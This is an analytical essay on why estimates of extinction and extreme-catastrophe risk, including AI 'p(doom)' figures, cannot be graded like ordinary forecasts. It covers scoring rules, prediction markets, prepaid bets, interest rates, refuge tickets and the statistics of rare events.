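# Why estimates of extinction and extreme-catastrophe risk cannot be scored, and how to judge them anyway

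## What scoring a probability means, and the estimates in dispute

An estimate of extinction risk is a probability that humanity will die out, usually from a particular cause and sometimes by a particular date. Researchers have made such estimates for asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases. In the last few years, most of the attention has gone to artificial intelligence, where people in the industry call the number p(doom). People can judge most kinds of forecasts by comparing a record of stated probabilities with what happened, but no such record can exist for human extinction. Some of the estimates are a hundred times larger than others, so anyone who has to act on them needs another way to decide how much weight each deserves.

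The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting his own estimate above 10% "within the next decade". Three days later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard showing the combined forecast of four AI models. It gave a 0.47% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance that it will do so by 2050. The institute's panel of human experts had estimated 2% for 2050.

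Any future in which AI kills everyone by 2036 is also one in which it kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Someone who gives the first outcome more than a 10% chance must therefore give the second at least the same chance, and ought to give it a higher one. So the gap between Hubinger and the forecasters is at least as wide as their figures suggest.

### Which event each figure is about

*Extinction* is the death of all humans. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors. An *extreme catastrophe* is a disaster that leaves survivors, and surveys usually set its threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity within a few years. For example, the panel question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of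 the people alive at the start. This definition has no upper limit, so it also includes extinction.

If a pandemic killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, it would be an extreme catastrophe but not an existential one. The reverse is also possible. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Such a loss could be existential even if most people lived through it.

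Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), unusually, says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI.

"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but the examples of "catastrophic" were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A tenth of humanity, by comparison, is about 800 million people. Scribner's article charts these results under a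 heading about how AI would kill us all.

People began citing two older estimates again alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, has given 10–20% for extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% on stage in September 2025, as reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The table also includes two figures from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a project involving 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

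| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes extinction | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Concerned experts; sceptical forecasters | 20%; 0.12% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
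| Expert panel | 0.3%; 2% | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models | 0.47%; 6% | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 272 surveyed experts | over 10%, for each of 18 risks | for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |

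Of the people cited here, only Hubinger and Hinton put a number on extinction itself, and only Hubinger gave a date. But his figure is a lower bound, so 11% and 90% would both satisfy it. Hinton hedged his estimate heavily, telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who produces such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes the BBC remark in *The problem with P(doom)*.

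Amodei's 25% has changed the most in the retelling. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". In the words Axios quotes, he doesn't mention extinction or set a deadline. The two numbers add up to 100%, so if he meant them literally, "really, really badly" covers every future that does not go very well, and humanity presumably survives in most of those.

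Amodei's recorded answer in that exchange is vaguer than any of the paraphrases of it. The same Axios report explained p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", while Axios' social media post about the exchange, which appears in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, had VandeHei asking whether AI "ends in disaster". The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* presented a range of 10 to 25% as the odds of civilization collapsing. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work depends on carefully worded questions, wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of "human extinction" within "the next few decades", and linked to the Axios report. These readings are understandable, since he was answering a question about p(doom), and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already listed him at 10–25% under the extinction reading.

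Hubinger's sentence was much clearer, but it was still changed in the retelling. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes it correctly, then a few lines later changes the deadline from a decade to 2030. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes Hubinger's view that current risks are low, but its summary drops the "more than" and adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the original sentence.

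### How forecasters get a grade

According to Harford, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, dealt with vague forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. A forecasting question *resolves* once the outcome is known, and the forecaster can then be scored.

The usual scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it stays dry.

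The squaring matters because it makes the rule *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster's report does not affect the second term. The first term is never negative and reaches zero only at *p* = *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

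A rule that used the unsquared gap between *p* and *x* would lack this property. Someone who believed the chance of rain was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%. Under that rule, anyone who thought a disaster was less than 50% likely would get the lowest expected penalty by saying 0%.

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so it is ln *p* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. This rule is also proper, because the expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* = *q*.

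The two rules treat small probabilities differently. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A third forecaster who had said 0% would get a Brier score of 1, hardly worse than the others, and a log score of minus infinity, which no amount of later success could offset. The Brier score is therefore a poor test of whether a forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, unless there are a great many forecasts to average.

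A single score says little in any case, since a good forecaster can be unlucky. Graders therefore average over many questions, and they also check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Take ten days, five of them cloudy in the morning and five clear. It rains on four of the cloudy days and on one of the clear days. Three forecasters cover the same ten days:

| Forecaster | Cloudy days | Clear days | Average Brier score | Average log score |
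|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| C | 95% | 5% | 0.18 | −0.64 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated because rain fell on 80% of the days given an 80% chance and on 20% of the days given a 20% chance. Forecaster B, who said 50% every morning and saw rain on half the days, is also perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The scores reflect this difference, while calibration alone does not. Forecaster C distinguished cloudy days from clear ones as well as A did but was overconfident each time, so the two surprises worsened C's score more than the eight successes improved it.

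Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can say whether a single forecast of 20% was well calibrated. Even ten days of forecasts leave plenty of doubt. If C's 5% had been exactly right for each of the five clear days, there would still have been about a 23% chance of rain on at least one of them.

### What a score requires

To calculate any of these scores, a grader needs a defined event, a deadline, someone to record the outcome, and enough comparable cases to tell skill from luck.

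Extinction is easy to define as the death of all humans, but whether AI caused it is easier to dispute. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, people could disagree about which of the two was the cause. The institute tries to settle this by asking its AI models about catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause". The cause of an extreme catastrophe could be disputed in the same way, but survivors could in principle count the dead and compare the total with the 10% threshold. An existential catastrophe that leaves people alive is harder to judge, because the definition requires the loss to be permanent. A survivor in 2100 could report that humanity had lost control of its future, but nobody could confirm then that it would never regain control.

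It is easy to set a deadline for each of the three events. Hinton's and Amodei's figures lack deadlines, a flaw that could be fixed by asking each man one more question.

Extinction differs from other forecast events because it would leave nobody to record it. If people are still alive in September 2036, any of them can look up Hubinger's forecast and record the outcome as 0, but if extinction had happened, nobody would be left to record a 1. Extreme catastrophes have this problem only partly or not at all, since they could leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive. Someone could still score the forecasts, provided that the records survived and anyone had time. That becomes doubtful for the worst disasters, which would leave only scattered groups.

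Extinction and extreme catastrophe both lack comparable cases against which to score forecasts. A rain forecaster can be tested every day, but AI has never killed anywhere near a tenth of humanity. Lesser harms will provide more tests. The same expert panel put a 62% chance on an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. But scores on such forecasts can't show whether skill at predicting harms of that size carries over to predicting the deaths of hundreds of millions. The panel's question about losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 will be resolved when that year ends, but it will provide only one test.

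## Why nobody can collect the score after extinction

Forecasters who know that nobody will grade them after extinction have a reason to report less than they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has probability *p* and reports *q*. The Brier penalty is *q*² if people survive, and there is none if everyone dies. The expected penalty is therefore

(1 − *p*)*q*².

An ordinary Brier score also includes the term *p*(1 − *q*)², which makes *q* = *p* the best report. Without that term, the best report is *q* = 0, whether the forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. The log score has the same flaw, because its expected value becomes (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 0.

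A different scoring formula would not help. If survivors give a reward *S*(*q*) for a report of *q*, a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is *p* expects (1 − *p*)*S*(*q*). Since *p* only scales the reward, the same report is best for an optimist and a pessimist. The same is true for an AI model that developers train by rewarding its forecasts.

Disasters that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem. If there is a chance *s* that somebody still grades forecasts afterwards, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*q*² + *ps*(1 − *q*)², which is lowest at

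*q* = *ps* / (1 − *p* + *ps*).

Someone who believes a disaster has a 10% chance of happening gets the best expected score by reporting 9.1% if grading is 90% likely to continue after the disaster, but only 1.1% if grading is 10% likely to continue. The distortion is probably slight for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and severe for one that leaves only a few scattered groups of survivors.

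### Extinction questions on public platforms

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the user jzima (2017) opened the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2100. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had made forecasts, and the combined forecast was 1%. In a comment found in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one Metaculus user had already recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability, because it earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about points if it doesn't.

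The user called the comment "pseudo humorous", and a reply under the forum post argued that the incentive is too weak to matter over such a long period. Another reply estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is still alive, and a 15% chance that a living user still cares, which multiply to roughly one in 10,000. So the points give forecasters little reason either to lie about 2100 or to think hard about it. The first reply conceded that questions with nearer deadlines are more exposed to the incentive.

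One such question is on Manifold, where people trade with a play currency called mana. Its market on human extinction before 2030 resolves NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030, but the rules don't cover any other outcome. When a trader complained, the creator replied that YES was of course the intention, but "I just can't promise that we'll be able to go about implementing that resolution". Manifold traders found one way for YES to pay out. The market uses a Metaculus definition that counts only biological humans, so if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, it could resolve YES and the uploads could collect their winnings.

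Leaving uploads aside, traders who care only about mana would never buy YES. They would buy NO, which pays in every future they live to see, but only while it earns more than their other trades. If those trades return 5% a year, a NO share that pays 1 mana in four years is worth 1/1.05⁴, or 0.82 mana, today. Traders would stop buying NO at that price, leaving the displayed extinction probability at 18% even if they all thought extinction was impossible. The displayed probability could also be lower, since only traders' wish to express an opinion keeps it from falling.

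*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* made both points about Manifold's extinction markets and concluded that they "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". In June 2026, a Manifold market with 814 traders put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%, while Metaculus put the chance of extinction from any cause by then at 1%. Anyone who thought 14% was absurd could have bought NO, but holding it until 2100 would have earned only about 0.2% a year.

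Betting on mass death instead of extinction removes only part of the problem. The Manifold market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur within three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI will kill everyone, commented there that in most cases where this happens, everybody dies. In his words, traders can bet only on the narrower case of AI "killing half a billion people without disrupting Manifold settlement". A pessimist like Yudkowsky could therefore give the market a low probability without contradicting himself.

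Questions that only concern worlds with survivors avoid this problem. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves N/A if humanity is extinct, so traders can answer it honestly, but their answers don't show how likely survival is. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the study of existential risk and proposes grading forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. The other option is to bet on extinction itself but hand over something of value before it happens.

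### Bets paid in advance

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan, the optimist, paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Under the full terms, in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect, but Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

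The prepayment matters because Yudkowsky gets the $100 in every future, while he owes the $200 only in those where people survive. If he thinks extinction has probability *p*, and discounts money by *r* a year for reasons unrelated to extinction, the bet is worth this much to him over 13 years:

100 − (1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)¹³.

He breaks even when *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2, which is about 6% at a real discount rate of 5% and about 35% at 2%. Someone who knows that he took the bet, but not his discount rate, can't tell whether he puts the risk at 6% or more, or at 35% or more. At a rate of 5.5% the lower limit falls to zero, so someone that impatient would accept the bet without fearing extinction at all.

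A shorter bet narrows the range. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250. Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still going on the same date in 2030. The table treats this as a four-year loan, although it is slightly shorter.

| Borrower's real discount rate | Break-even belief, 2017 bet | Break-even belief, 2026 bet |
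|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | accepts at any belief | 27% |

These figures assume that the borrower is certain to pay if alive. If there is a chance *d* of default, the lender collects with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the two risks can't be separated from the price alone. A lender who demands double the money back may be worried about extinction or may only doubt that the borrower will repay.

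Caplan described the 2017 bet as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. This makes sense from his side. Extinction would wipe out a savings account as well as Yudkowsky's debt, so its probability doesn't affect which of the two is the better use of his $100. It matters to him only if he would otherwise spend the money now.

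A pessimist with good credit would do better to borrow from a bank at 2% than to take Caplan's offer, however likely extinction is, because the bank can't collect after extinction either. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their last years. He sees this as a sign that they don't take their own view seriously, but I don't think it shows that much.

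Someone who puts the risk at 50% still has an even chance of having to repay. Scrooge McDuck points out that heavy debt is a bad strategy even for people who expect extinction soon.

People also make these bets for reasons that have little to do with the odds. Yudkowsky's terms required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. In an earlier bet with Colbourn, which runs to the end of 2027, Vasco Grilo wanted to raise money for animal welfare. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom after it arrived at about 90%. Two people that far apart would both accept almost any terms between their estimates, so the terms they settle on are weak evidence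 of what either believes.

### Reading extinction risk from interest rates

Every bond is a bet paid in advance, since the lender hands over money now and collects only if there is a later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fear of extinction should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and when savings are scarce, borrowers must offer more for them. In the simplest model the real rate follows the Ramsey rule,

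*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *σ* measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. An annual risk of extinction adds to *ρ* almost one for one. Faster growth also raises the rate, because people who expect to be rich later see less need to save. With *σ* at 1 and impatience at 1%, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and an AI boom with growth of 30% would give 31%.

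There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where families saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But both studies concern individual deaths, and neither measures an interest rate.

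Basil Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75% in an interview recorded on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what investors would demand if they expected either explosive growth or extinction. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a January 2023 blog post, they wrote that rates were low either because transformative AI is a long way off or because markets are badly wrong about it.

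The Ramsey rule also shows roughly how sensitive this test is. Hubinger's 10% within a decade, spread evenly, is slightly over 1% a year, so it would add about one percentage point to the real rate. A 50% chance within a decade would add about seven points. The expert panel's 2% by 2050 would add less than a tenth of a point, even if every catastrophe it covers ended in extinction. A rate of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with investors expecting a 50% chance of extinction, but a one-point difference is easy to miss. Halperin says long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the depths of the COVID recession, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. AI companies' borrowing for data centres probably pushes rates up too.

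Credit risk also causes errors. Estimated real interest rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars, which Chow and colleagues suspect reflects the risk that governments would default. They correct modern rates using the price of insurance against default, but have to assume that lenders would recover 60% of their money in a default, in every country and period. Even after the correction, expected growth explains only about a quarter of the variation in the level of inflation-linked rates, and a tenth or less of the variation in their changes.

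A more serious objection is that the prospect of AI might lower interest rates by making people save more. Uncertainty about future income makes people save as a precaution. Nicholas Decker, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), adds that if future goods are much better than today's, as television was better than what came before, a dollar may buy more happiness later, and people may save more. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth, but point out that extinction risk would still push rates up. This supports the predicted effect of extinction risk but leaves the test weaker, because extra saving could lower rates and hide the rise.

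The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models that disagree about how AI would affect interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households' wealth when AI arrives will determine how much AI labour they control. Competition for that wealth could raise rates to 10–16% even with no risk of extinction. A year later, Maresca modelled households with different holdings and found that the risk-free rate fell to near zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%, in a paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If the second model is right, low rates can't rule out either a boom or a substantial fear of extinction.

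Bond market reactions to AI news don't settle the matter. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major model releases, and its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates. At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

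On the simplest reading, an average release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. But "extreme" includes both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, since a bond is worthless in either. A drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual growth could also explain the fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that require no change in either estimate: AI may shift wealth towards people who save more, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author also consider explanations other than lower growth expectations.

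Traders have little chance to correct a market that underrates the risk of extinction. Someone who sees the danger can bet on rising yields, but even a correct forecast of extinction pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings.

### Tickets to a refuge

Comparing bond and share prices doesn't reveal the risk of extinction either, because extinction would make both worthless and so doesn't affect the ratio between their prices. A more useful asset would gain value as disaster approached. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one in *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, a transferable ticket to a place in a shelter on a particular future date. He imagined a refuge in a mine, with years of food and a permanent population that included forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers. People who feared a disaster around that date would bid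 up the ticket's price, and they could benefit without waiting for anyone to settle a bet.

The price of a refuge ticket would also reflect interest rates and how rich the buyers were. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested pairing each refuge with an equally spartan resort that offers little protection, such as a cheap hotel with the refuge dug beneath it. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would then be the indicator of disaster risk. Hanson estimated that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at under $14,000 per person per year.

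Turning that indicator into a probability takes more assumptions. Suppose an ordinary stay is worth $1,000 in either place, and a refuge ticket sells for two resort tickets. The extra $1,000 is what buyers will pay for protection. If they think they have a 50% chance of arriving in time and getting in, and value surviving the disaster at $1 million, the price implies a 0.2% chance of disaster. If they value survival at $5 million, it implies 0.04%. Richer buyers would presumably pay more to survive, so the resort comparison removes only some of the effect of wealth.

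Changes in the ratio could be more informative than its level. Hanson would sell some tickets valid only if a given policy goes ahead, such as a programme to cool the climate, and others valid only if it doesn't. A higher ratio for the first kind would suggest that traders think the policy makes disaster more likely. The risk that guards turn ticket holders away would spoil this comparison only if it also depended on the policy. That could easily happen in a war, and one reader of *Refuge Markets* expected those in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as a crisis began. Another Overcoming Bias reader doubted that a ticket holder would reach the shelter in time. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* raises the separate problem that people are irrational about existential risks and markets do little to correct this.

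Even a well-run ticket market would not measure the risk of extinction itself. If the people in the refuge survive, humanity is not extinct, so buyers are paying for protection against disasters that leave survivors. A refuge ticket is worth no more than a resort ticket against a disaster that would kill everyone in the refuge too, so the ratio of their prices would not change however likely that disaster became.

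## Why rare events give too few trials to compare two estimates

Survivors of an extreme catastrophe could still grade forecasts, but such events are so rare that they would learn very little about whose estimate was better, even with complete records. For example, analysts have studied the risk of nuclear war since the 1940s, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

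### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. A year without war had a probability of 99.9% according to the first and 99% according to the second. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the two, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009.

Someone who began the year thinking the two forecasters were equally likely to be right should end it favouring the first by 1.009 to 1. If the risk is the same every year, each quiet year multiplies the odds by the same factor, so reaching 10 to 1 takes ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 250 quiet years.

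The 81 years since 1945 have moved the odds to only about 2 to 1 in favor of the lower estimate. This is weak evidence, and the disagreement matters, because a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over a century, while 1% a year adds up to 63%. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if it never falls.

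The record does count heavily against high estimates, leaving aside whether survival biases it:

| Constant annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Odds in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.93 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 44% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3% | 8% | 11 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 59 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 4,700 to 1 |

The 81 years since 1945 without such a catastrophe are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%. But they barely distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, and another 81 such years would hardly help.

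A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than a quiet period. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of an extreme catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 10%, a gap about as wide as that between some estimates for AI. A quiet decade favours the lower estimate by 0.997/0.9, or 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher one by 10/0.3, or 33 to 1, so only a catastrophe could settle the argument quickly.

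### How little a wrong estimate costs

The Brier score hardly notices errors of this kind. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected penalty for the error is

(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001.

A forecaster who exaggerates a rare risk a hundredfold can receive the same scoring penalty as a rain forecaster who says 31% when the true chance is 30%, a mistake that nobody would care about.

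The log score is more sensitive, but the gap between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so it builds up no faster than the odds above. A cleverer formula would not speed this up much, because the shortage is in the data. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites a classic theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which shows that no test of two fully specified hypotheses is more powerful than one based on this ratio of probabilities.

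Scoring is even harder when forecasters give a whole distribution, such as one for the number of people that war will kill next year. The *tail* of that distribution covers the very largest wars. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can earn almost the same expected score as the true distribution.

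The proof mixes two forecasts. Suppose the true distribution gives a 0.01% chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, and a much more pessimistic forecast gives a 10% chance. A blend of 99% the true distribution and 1% the pessimistic forecast gives about 0.11%. That is eleven times too high, but the expected Brier penalty on that question is only about one in a million. Reducing the pessimistic forecast's share further can bring the expected penalty arbitrarily close to zero. However small that share is, the pessimistic forecast still determines the blend's probabilities for sufficiently large wars, so the blend and the truth can differ there by any factor.

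Asking forecasters only how quickly the tail thins out doesn't work either. If 999,999 wars in a million come from a process that rarely produces huge death tolls, and the remaining one comes from a process that often does, the tail is heavy, because the rare process accounts for nearly all of the largest wars. But almost every war a grader sees comes from the common process. Any scoring function that gives "light" a better score than "heavy" for the common process alone will also do so for this mixture, so the forecaster scores better by giving the wrong answer.

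These results concern the far end of a distribution and don't rule out scoring a question with a fixed threshold. "Will more than a tenth of humanity die?" is an ordinary yes/no question, and Brehmer and Strokorb accept that some less extreme properties of a tail, such as high quantiles, are easier to score. For those questions, the problem is mostly that there are too few cases. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that rare events can require large samples even with suitable scores.

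The far end matters because some estimates of extinction risk come from extending a trend into it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending that trend to a death toll equal to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years.

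titotal recommends not taking this number very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The study also found that the exponent of the power law had varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

### Grading only the disasters

People usually check forecasts after something has gone wrong. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a court later sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Courts don't try experts who warn of an earthquake that doesn't come, although forecasters can also be wrong by overstating a risk.

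Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. If graders look only at the years in which a disaster happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* expects a Brier penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)².

This is lowest at *q* = 1, whatever the forecaster believes, so the best report here is 100%. With extinction, the best report was 0 because the forecast is graded only if the disaster doesn't happen.

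Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Their "perfect" forecaster used all the available information, while an "extremist" always added a large constant to the perfect forecast. Over all the cases, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, about ten times the perfect forecaster's 0.67. When they graded only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. In a similar simulation with full probability forecasts, the perfect forecaster still scored better on the extreme cases if the outcomes were predictable enough. The dilemma is therefore worst where outcomes are hardest to predict, which makes forecasts of catastrophe harder to judge.

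In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real forecasts. They compared a physics-based weather model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally scored best when they graded only the records that occurred. When they also counted false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. It had predicted heat records about one and a half times as often as they happened, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms.

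The score that counted false alarms is also biased, because it can penalise them more heavily than misses. For most people who worry about catastrophes, missing a hazard is the worse mistake, and Biegert and colleagues caution that the score may not suit people in that position.

Statisticians have designed scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. Under these rules, the perfect forecaster again ranked first in simulations by Lerch and colleagues. But when a sample contained no outcomes in the extreme region, the forecaster who had given that region the lower probability automatically got the better score. Nuclear forecasts have been in this position since 1945, so the best score each year has gone to whoever gave the lowest probability, even if it was zero.

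Lerch and colleagues recommend grading every case, whether or not the event happened. Checking calibration is also safe, since it groups cases by forecast instead of by outcome. But testing a 1% annual forecast of nuclear war this way would require hundreds of years with that forecast. Even if 1% is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that a century passes without a war.

Praise for someone who predicted the last disaster deserves the same caution. Lerch and colleagues cite a study of economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, in which those who were best at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

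### Years that are not repeated trials

The 250-year calculation assumed that the risk stays constant. In the mid-20th century, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson made a similar assumption about wars, proposing that they begin at a steady average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this model on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found that it still fits.

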